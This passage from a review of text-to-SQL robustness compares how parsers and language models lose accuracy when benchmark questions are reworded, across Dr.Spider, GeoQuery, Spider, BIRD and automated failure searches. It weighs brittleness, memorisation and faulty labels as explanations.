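Spider-Syn changes single words or short phrases, while Chang and colleagues tested rewritten sentences in Dr.Spider. Nine of Dr.Spider's tests reword the question, and the others edit the database or change the question's meaning. The table gives execution accuracy before and after rewording for PICARD, an existing parser fine-tuned on Spider, and for Codex, which received only a prompt.

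| What the rewording changes | Example | PICARD | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word for an SQL operation | "the highest number of flights" → "the most flights" | 72.6 → 66.3 | 63.8 → 55.5 |
| SQL operation left implicit | "count the number of dogs" → "how many dogs" | 85.0 → 82.7 | 88.5 → 85.2 |
| Word for a column | "each type of pet" → "each category of pets" | 71.0 → 57.2 | 68.4 → 54.7 |
| Column implied by the question word | "the name of teachers" → "which teachers" | 86.9 → 64.9 | 80.8 → 51.1 |
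| Column implied by a description | "worked the greatest number of year" → "worked the longest" | 58.8 → 56.3 | 68.9 → 46.2 |
| Column implied by a value | "first name Timmothy and the last name Ward" → "Timmothy Ward" | 82.9 → 69.4 | 86.2 → 71.4 |
| Form of a value | "USA" → "US" | 72.5 → 53.0 | 72.1 → 59.9 |
| Several of these at once | "students who are older than 20" → "students over 20" | 74.4 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 53.7 |
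| General rewording | "What is the average..." → "Show me your data on the average..." | 79.6 → 78.3 | 76.6 → 69.7 |
| Average of the nine tests | | 76.0 → 65.0 | 75.3 → 60.8 |

PICARD's accuracy fell by 11 points on average across the nine tests, but by only 1.3 on general rewording, which keeps the words for columns, values and SQL operations. It failed much more often when the rewording removed or changed a word that it used to find a column or value, so new sentence patterns were not its main difficulty. The average counts each test equally, although the tests range from 119 to 2,819 questions. Weighted by the number of questions, PICARD's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 68.3%.

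PICARD did worst on questions reworded to drop the word "name" and ask "which teachers", and on those that wrote a value differently from the database. Codex did even worse on the "which" questions. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because Codex learned from descriptions in computer code, which name things more explicitly than people do in conversation, but they call this subjective because Codex's makers had not published its full details.

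Matching question words to stored values could help a parser, even though matching them to column names had made RAT-SQL fragile. Chang and colleagues compared two versions of T5-3B, the language model on which PICARD is based. One version also received any database values that resembled words in the question, placed beside their column names. After rewordings that changed the form of a value, this version scored 46.4% and the other 35.8%. It could see how the database spelled the value and copy that spelling into the query. When a question word only implied the column, the added values did not help the parser keep its correct answers. It kept 71.9% with them and 74.5% without them.

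Bigger models were more accurate but lost about as many points under perturbation as smaller ones. Average accuracy fell from 53.9% to 40.3% for the smallest T5 model and from 68.2% to 54.9% for T5-3B. Because T5-3B started higher, it kept a larger share of its correct answers, 76.0% compared with 67.1% for the smallest model.

### Codex on GeoQuery

Zhuo and colleagues studied Codex in more detail, using a 175-billion-parameter version. They gave it a description of GeoQuery's tables, along with some of the rows, and asked for SQL. The 182 test questions needed query patterns absent from the training set. With no example questions in the prompt, Codex got 57.1% of the original questions right, but only 31.9% after a paraphrasing program had rewritten them. Typos lowered its accuracy only to 53.8%, a net loss of six questions.

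They also tried prompts with up to 50 question-query pairs from the training set:

| Edit to the question | No examples | 5 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 66.5% | 84.6% |
| Typos in two words | 53.8% | 63.2% | 82.4% |
| Delete two words | 50.5% | 59.3% | 75.3% |
| Replace two words | 42.3% | 54.4% | 67.0% |
| Insert two words | 38.5% | 51.6% | 61.0% |
| Swap two words | 37.4% | 52.2% | 63.1% |
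| Append "who is who" and similar phrases | 35.7% | 48.4% | 59.9% |
| Paraphrase | 31.9% | 44.5% | 57.3% |

Typos had little effect on Codex, whereas the parser that Xu and colleagues tested became much less accurate as misspelled words accumulated. Codex had trained on far more text, which probably included many misspellings. Its loss of accuracy on paraphrased questions is harder to dismiss. One paraphrase turned "what can you tell me about the population of missouri" into "What information can you provide on Missouri's population?", which plainly means the same thing. Human experts picked the best of ten candidates for each question, but some of the other edits may still have been faulty because all ten candidates could be wrong.

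The appended phrases are more doubtful. Zhuo and colleagues added five short phrases, from "who is who" to "where is where", to the end of the question about Missouri. A sensible reader would ignore them and look up the population, so the old query is arguably still correct. However, the phrases are worded as questions, and "who is who" is an ordinary way to ask someone to identify the people in a group. The same edit was made to questions from Scholar, a dataset about academic publications, where a parser could reasonably interpret "who is who" as a request for authors' names. The edited text also fails the stricter condition that the two utterances have exactly the same meaning. The drop to 35.7% shows that irrelevant text can disrupt Codex, but it is weak evidence about meaning-preserving perturbations. A statement such as "Missouri is Missouri" would have been a fairer distraction because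 it isn't a question.

Examples in the prompt raised accuracy on every kind of edited question, but the gap between originals and paraphrases was 25 points with no examples and 27 with fifty. Zhuo and colleagues report that average robust accuracy rose from 75.7% with five examples to 83.2% with fifty. The second figure is too high to fit their other results. With fifty examples, Codex got 84.6% of the originals right and an average of 66.6% of the edited questions. Even if Codex had answered the original correctly every time it got the edited version right, robust accuracy could be at most 66.6/84.6, or 78.7%. The same limit for five examples is 80.3%. The examples clearly made Codex better at GeoQuery, but the results do not show that it kept a larger share of its correct answers as the number of examples grew from five to fifty.

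Paraphrased questions helped less in the prompt than they had in training. Zhuo and colleagues first prompted Codex with ten ordinary examples, and its accuracy on the original questions was 74.4%. Adding paraphrases of those examples raised this to 75.5%, while adding ten more ordinary examples raised it to 79.7%. Reported robust accuracy was almost the same in both cases, at 78.5% with the paraphrases and 78.7% with the extra ordinary examples. Unlike a paraphrase, which repeats a query already in the prompt, a new example can show Codex another query as well as another way of asking.

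The choice of examples seemed to matter too. Zhuo and colleagues grouped the training questions by vocabulary and took one from each group, which gave fifty examples with varied wording. With these, Codex scored 85.6% on the original questions, compared with 74.2% with fifty chosen at random. But another random set of fifty had given 84.6%, so most of the apparent advantage could be due to an unlucky draw.

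## Tests on language models, 2025 and 2026, and three explanations of the losses

General-purpose language models now do much of the work that specially trained parsers used to do, and their accuracy also falls when researchers reword the questions. The cause is harder to identify than it was for the older parsers, because the models' training data may include the test questions and because language models now write most of the rewordings.

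### Ten rewordings for each Spider query

Safarzadeh and colleagues took 1,000 examples from Spider's development set. Each model wrote ten questions from each gold query, by the method described earlier, and then had to turn its own questions back into SQL. The execution accuracies were:

| Model | Original questions | Reworded | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% | 10.3 |
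| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% | 65.2% | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% | 20.4 |

The smallest model lost twice as many points as the larger Llama models, but it was tested on questions it had generated itself, so worse questions may explain the larger loss.

Most of Llama 3.3 70B's loss in accuracy after rewording came from queries that sort. Of the 996 questions in this part of the analysis, 222 had a gold query with `ORDER BY`. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 46.8% on those and from 77.8% to 72.5% on the rest, so 22% of the questions accounted for about 60% of the lost answers. The paper concludes that the model is especially vulnerable to rewording when a query needs explicit ordering. The rewordings may also have left out the sort order or changed how many rows the question asks for, in which case a sensible answer would be marked wrong.

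The check on meaning was weak. Safarzadeh and colleagues scored each rewording with Sentence-BERT, judged from examples that scores above 0.6 meant a faithful paraphrase, and found that more than 98% of the rewordings passed. Their "distribution of countries" question shows that a rewording can leave out a lot and still count as equivalent. Another example, which scored 0.60, replaces a question about which grade has the most high schoolers with one about which grade "the majority" of students are in. If no grade has more than half of the students, the new question has no answer.

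They also measured how much luck was involved. They ran GPT-4o mini ten times on each original question and once on each of ten rewordings, and reported how often at least one of k answers was right:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question repeated | 76.0% | 78.6% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Different rewordings | 67.1% | 76.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

In each row, the chance that two answers are both right is twice the first figure minus the second. For the repeated question it is 2 × 76.0 − 78.6 = 73.4%, so a model that was right once was right again 73.4/76.0 = 97% of the time. For two rewordings of the same question, the figure is 57.7/67.1 = 86%. After a correct answer, a model therefore got a reworded question wrong about four times as often as a repeated one (14% against 3%), although faulty rewordings contribute to the 14%. The last column also suggests that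 a user whose question fails is more likely to get a right answer by rephrasing it than by asking it again.

The losses were much smaller on BIRD. The paper's breakdown by query type implies that Llama 3.3 70B fell from about 55.3% to 53.2%.

### Rewordings ranked by grammatical distance

*SPENCE*, a follow-up by the same lead author, used GPT-5 to write the rewordings for every model, which makes the models easier to compare. GPT-5 wrote ten rewordings of each question, again from the gold query and schema. A program then represented the grammatical structure of each sentence as a tree and counted the nodes it had to insert, delete or replace to turn the original question's tree into the rewording's. It ranked each question's rewordings by this count, from 1 (closest to the original) to 10. An embedding model removed rewordings whose similarity to the original was too low.

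The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. Besides Spider and BIRD, they used SParC and CoSQL, two sets of conversations about databases. They reworded only the last question in each conversation.

To measure whether losses grow with distance, they used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of ranks. If n_c is the number of pairs in which the more distant rewording had the higher accuracy relative to the original, n_d the number in which it had the lower, and n the number of ranks, then

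τ = (n_c − n_d) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Ten ranks make 45 pairs. For Llama 3.1 405B on Spider, τ was −0.96, which means that the more distant rewording did worse in 44 of the 45. These are the averages over the six models:

| Benchmark | Released | Mean τ |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

Kendall's τ measures only the direction of a trend, so a steady loss of a tenth of a point per rank would also give −1. On Spider, however, every model lost more than 10 points at the most distant ranks, whereas on BIRD the differences stayed near zero and several models gained slightly at the closest ranks.

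One of the printed failures shows how small the trigger can be. The original question is "What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from?", and the model answered it correctly:

```
SELECT DISTINCT Country FROM singer WHERE Age > 20
```

When the rewording used "unique countries" or "different countries" instead, the model left out `DISTINCT`, so a country with several such singers appeared several times. This is an error, because all three adjectives mean that the list should have no repeats. The paper's table also includes a rewording that begins "From how many unique countries", and the model answered it with a query that counts the countries. That query is correct for the rewording, which mistakenly changed the question from a request for a list to a request for a count.

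The researchers reran the Spider test with Llama 4 Maverick writing the rewordings, to check that GPT-5's style had not caused the losses. Accuracy at rank 10 fell by 7.9 points for the smaller gpt-oss, 8.0 for Llama 3.3 70B and 6.2 for o3-mini. The researchers describe the slopes as comparable to those with GPT-5, but GPT-5's most distant rewordings had lowered every model's accuracy by more than 10 points. Accuracy fell with both writers, but the size of the drop seems to depend on which model writes the rewordings.

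### An automated search for failures

SAGE is the worst-case search by Wang and colleagues described earlier. For each question the tested model has answered correctly, a language model (Qwen3-32B) proposes three weaknesses that the question might expose, looks up similar failures from earlier in the search, and writes an edit. The edit can reword the question and its hint, or it can rewrite the descriptions of some columns, whether or not the query needs them. A second copy of Qwen3-32B checks that the old answer is still correct. If the tested model then fails, SAGE adds a general description of the failure to its list. The search runs for up to three rounds, which allows up to 21 attempts per question.

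These are the shares of previously solved questions on which the search found a failure:

| Model | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.5% | 66.3% |
| OmniSQL-32B | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| Inf-rl-qwen-32B | 69.0% | 48.1% |
| Average | 77.0% | 58.5% |

Two of the Spider figures don't fit the accuracies in the same table. Gemma-3's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 12.4%, which implies failures on 85% of the solved questions, and Inf-rl-qwen's fell from 87.7% to 56.2%, which implies 36%. With these implied rates, the average would be 61%, so the overall result hardly changes.

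The number of genuine failures among these depends on the checking model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues had three annotators with text-to-SQL expertise judge 100 edits. For each edit, the annotators saw the original question, its gold answer, the edited question and the schema. The checker matched their majority verdict 89.3% of the time. The team also had GPT-5.1 review 2,000 edits that the checker had approved. Its verdict matched the checker's for 93.2% of them (96.5% of edited questions, 95.6% of edits to irrelevant columns and 87.4% of edits to relevant columns).

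A 7% error rate among approved edits could account for a much larger share of the failures, because faulty edits are concentrated there. On BIRD the search needed about six attempts for each distinct failure, so roughly 17% of attempts produced one. If 7% of approved edits were faulty and every one of them registered as a failure, they would make up about two-fifths of the failures. That is a rough upper limit, since a model sometimes answers the original question despite the change in meaning and is wrongly marked correct. The instructions may also have caused faults. The writing model was told to preserve the answer but also to introduce "more contextual framing, ambiguity, or reasoning cues", and an ambiguous question may have several correct queries.

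### Dr.Spider with newer parsers

Dr.Spider's rewordings passed a human review, so its results are easier to trust. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *VCoT-SQL*, trained three open models of about 7 billion parameters to reason through a query clause by clause, with a second model to correct the result. They then ran all 17 of Dr.Spider's tests. The table gives average execution accuracy before and after the edits:

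| Base model | Question reworded | Database edited | Meaning changed | All 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiYanSQL-QwenCoder-7B | 87.3 → 76.6 | 87.0 → 73.5 | 86.6 → 84.2 | 87.1 → 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 84.8 → 74.9 | 85.0 → 72.5 | 85.7 → 81.7 | 85.1 → 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 85.8 → 74.2 | 86.2 → 69.6 | 84.3 → 82.3 | 85.4 → 75.8 |

The accuracy of PICARD, the best fine-tuned parser in the 2023 study, fell from 76.0% to 65.0% on the reworded questions. The best of the new parsers is about 11 points more accurate than PICARD both before and after rewording, so its loss is almost the same. Progress on the reworded questions seems to have slowed for small models. *DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists 75.2% for CodeS-15B, a parser from 2023.

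### What each explanation predicts

Models may be brittle to wording, they may have memorised the benchmarks, or the rewordings and gold labels may be faulty. All three can be true at once, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Models are brittle to wording | Losses remain when experts have checked the rewordings, and when the model cannot have seen the test questions |
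| Models memorised the benchmarks | Losses are large on old public questions and disappear on new ones |
| Rewordings or gold labels are faulty | Losses shrink as the checks become stricter |

### Faulty rewordings and wrong labels

*SPENCE* reports a human check of 300 rewordings, those ranked 1, 5 and 10 for each of 100 Spider questions. Annotators judged more than 85% of them equivalent to the originals. As calculated earlier, a fault rate of 15% can by itself lower a parser's score by about 11.5 points, which is about as much as the models lost at the most distant ranks.

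The researchers reply that the share of equivalent rewordings did not vary systematically with rank, so faulty rewordings can't explain why losses grew with distance. The reasoning is sound, but with only 100 rewordings at each rank and a fault rate near 15%, the difference in fault rate between two ranks has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The fault rate could easily have risen from 10% to 20% unnoticed, which would account for nearly 8 points of extra loss.

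A comparison with Dr.Spider also suggests that some of the reworded questions are faulty. Safarzadeh and colleagues designed their rewordings to stay close to the names in the schema, so the nearest match in Dr.Spider is its "general rewording" test. PICARD lost 1.3 points and Codex 6.9 on expert-checked rewordings of that kind, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 10.2 on rewordings checked only by a similarity score. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the larger loss is what one would expect if faulty questions caused a good part of it.

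Gold labels contain errors too. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SQLoom*, had a language model flag suspicious annotations in Spider's training set whenever their own parser disagreed with them, and then reviewed each case by hand. They corrected 378 annotations. The most common problems were:

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| The comparison of results rejects a correct prediction | 163 |
| The question is underspecified and the gold query returns extra columns | 71 |
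| The question is underspecified and the gold query leaves out columns | 37 |
| The logic of the gold query contradicts the question | 31 |

Spider has roughly 8,700 training examples, so the confirmed faults affect about 4% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the audit could find only the errors that made the parser disagree. The audit also did not cover the development set, which most robustness tests use. For BIRD, the expert audits that Dave and colleagues cite found errors in more than half of the Mini-Dev items examined.

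A wrong gold query does not necessarily cause a loss, because a parser can be marked wrong on both the original question and the rewording. Underspecified questions are a bigger problem, because a slight change of wording can make a model switch from one reasonable choice of columns to another.

Wrong labels can also hide a loss in accuracy. One BIRD question in *SPENCE* asks for the number of active and closed "District Community Day Schools" in Alpine County, but all ten of GPT-5's rewordings ask about schools in general. GPT-5 wrote them from the gold query, so the gold query probably omits the school type too. If so, a parser that followed the original question exactly would be marked wrong on it but right on every rewording. BIRD has many faulty labels, so gains of this kind may have offset some of the real losses there.

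### Memorised benchmarks

The main evidence for memorisation is the contrast between old and new benchmarks. Spider has been public since 2018, and a model that had seen its questions during training might recall the answer to a familiar wording and struggle with an unfamiliar one. *SPENCE* argues that ordinary brittleness would have produced similar losses on BIRD, which has more complex queries. It also found that longer questions did not explain the pattern, and that for GPT-4o mini the pattern held among rewordings with similar word overlap. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is correlational, since the benchmarks differ in difficulty and annotation style as well as age.

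Unlike Spider, BIRD also supplies expert hints, and Nan and colleagues show that these often overlap word for word with the gold query. For a question about the free meal rate in schools, the hint gives the exact formula, including both column names. When the researchers removed the overlap, the accuracy of CodeS-7B fell from 57.2% to 41.7%. If a test rewords the question but keeps such a hint, the model still receives much of the answer, so small losses on BIRD do not show that the models had never seen the benchmark.

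The scoring rules may also contribute. BIRD's official script ignores repeated rows, so it would accept the three "distinct countries" queries that lack `DISTINCT`. If the researchers used that script for BIRD and a stricter one for Spider, the same omission would lower the score only on Spider.

Two older results show that parsers can lose this much accuracy without having memorised the test questions. Coarse2Fine learned only from GeoQuery's 600 training questions, and it lost 9 points when questions were reworded. RAT-SQL without BERT had no pretrained language model that could have memorised Spider's test questions, yet synonyms reduced its accuracy from 62.7% to 33.6%.

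Recall of exact answers is also a poor explanation for the results on Dr.Spider's meaning-changing edits. A parser that had memorized a question and its query should often have repeated that query when "more than one" was changed to "at least one". The best parser in *VCoT-SQL* lost only 2.4 points on such edits, compared with 10.7 on rewordings. It could still have memorized the general shape of a query and filled in the new detail, so this result is not evidence against looser familiarity.

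There is some direct evidence that models have an advantage on Spider. *SPENCE* cites a 2024 study in which Ranaldi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did much worse on Termite, a new dataset it had presumably not seen, than on Spider. However, a gap between two datasets doesn't show how much of the loss from rewording comes from memorisation. A better test would reword questions written after a model's training ended. Dave and colleagues describe LiveSQLBench as built for contamination-free evaluation, which would make it a suitable source. If memorisation is the main cause of the loss, rewording those questions should barely reduce the model's accuracy.

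### Brittleness to wording

Dr.Spider provides the best evidence that some of the loss is real. If about 5% of its rewordings are faulty, as the reviewers' agreement suggested, the best 7-billion-parameter parser's accuracy on the valid ones is 76.6/0.95, or about 80.6%. Its real loss would then be 6.7 points, and the faulty rewordings would account for the other 4.

SAGE's failure rates are also higher than chance and faulty edits can easily explain. In one version of the test, Wang and colleagues edited only the question and its hint, which allowed at most nine attempts per question. They found failures on 73.8% of the BIRD questions that Gemma-3 had solved. Suppose each attempt had a 7% chance of a spurious failure, about half from random error (using GPT-4o mini's 3% on repeated questions) and half from faulty edits. Nine independent attempts would then produce at least one spurious failure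 on 1 − 0.93⁹ = 48% of questions, well below 73.8%. This estimate is uncertain because Gemma-3 may be less consistent on BIRD than GPT-4o mini is on Spider. Repeating each original question nine times would show how many failures are due to chance.

GPT-4o's result is harder to attribute to spurious failures. Wang and colleagues ran only one round on it, using weaknesses the program had learned from Gemma-3, yet GPT-4o still failed on 65.8% of the questions it had solved. One round allows three attempts per question, so even a 10% rate of spurious failures per attempt would account for failures on only about 27% of questions. However, two of the three attempts edit column descriptions, so the 65.8% figure measures sensitivity to changes in the whole prompt, not only in the question.

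Rewording can also help a model, which is hard to explain by the model's memory of the original wording. In *SQLSpace*, Srikanth, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get wrong, and report that rewriting those questions can raise accuracy.

Training seems to reduce the problem, though by very different amounts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,580 failures that the search had found with Gemma-3. The fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 4.4% to 9.6% under a new search and from 42.6% to 52.9% on ordinary BIRD questions. The search still broke about four-fifths of the model's correct answers.

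Fu and colleagues had far more success with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters. Ordinary training rewards a parser for copying the gold query but does little to discourage near misses. They added pairs of queries that differ in a single decision, such as `>= 2` and `> 2` for "at least two", and trained the model to prefer the correct one. The model scored 88.7% on Spider's development set and lost at most 0.6 points on three altered versions of Spider, including Spider-Syn. The best parser in *VCoT-SQL* fell from 88.0% to 80.4% on Spider-Syn, and GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 74.2%. The three altered versions contain few freely reworded questions. If the result also holds on such questions, brittleness comes from how developers train parsers, not from a fixed limit of language models.

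### Models that these tests leave out

The newest general-purpose model that these studies tested as a parser on reworded questions is gpt-oss, from August 2025. It is well behind the leading models of late 2026, and none of the studies ran a rewording test on those models. The closest experiment, in *VCoT-SQL*, used GPT-5.4 to correct another model's queries, which raised accuracy on Spider-Syn from 77.6% to 79.3%. GPT-5.4 did not write the original queries, so the result provides little evidence about its own sensitivity to wording.

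Model size is a poor predictor of how the leaders would do. Llama 3.1 405B lost as many points as Llama 3.3 70B, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model lost almost none on its three tests.
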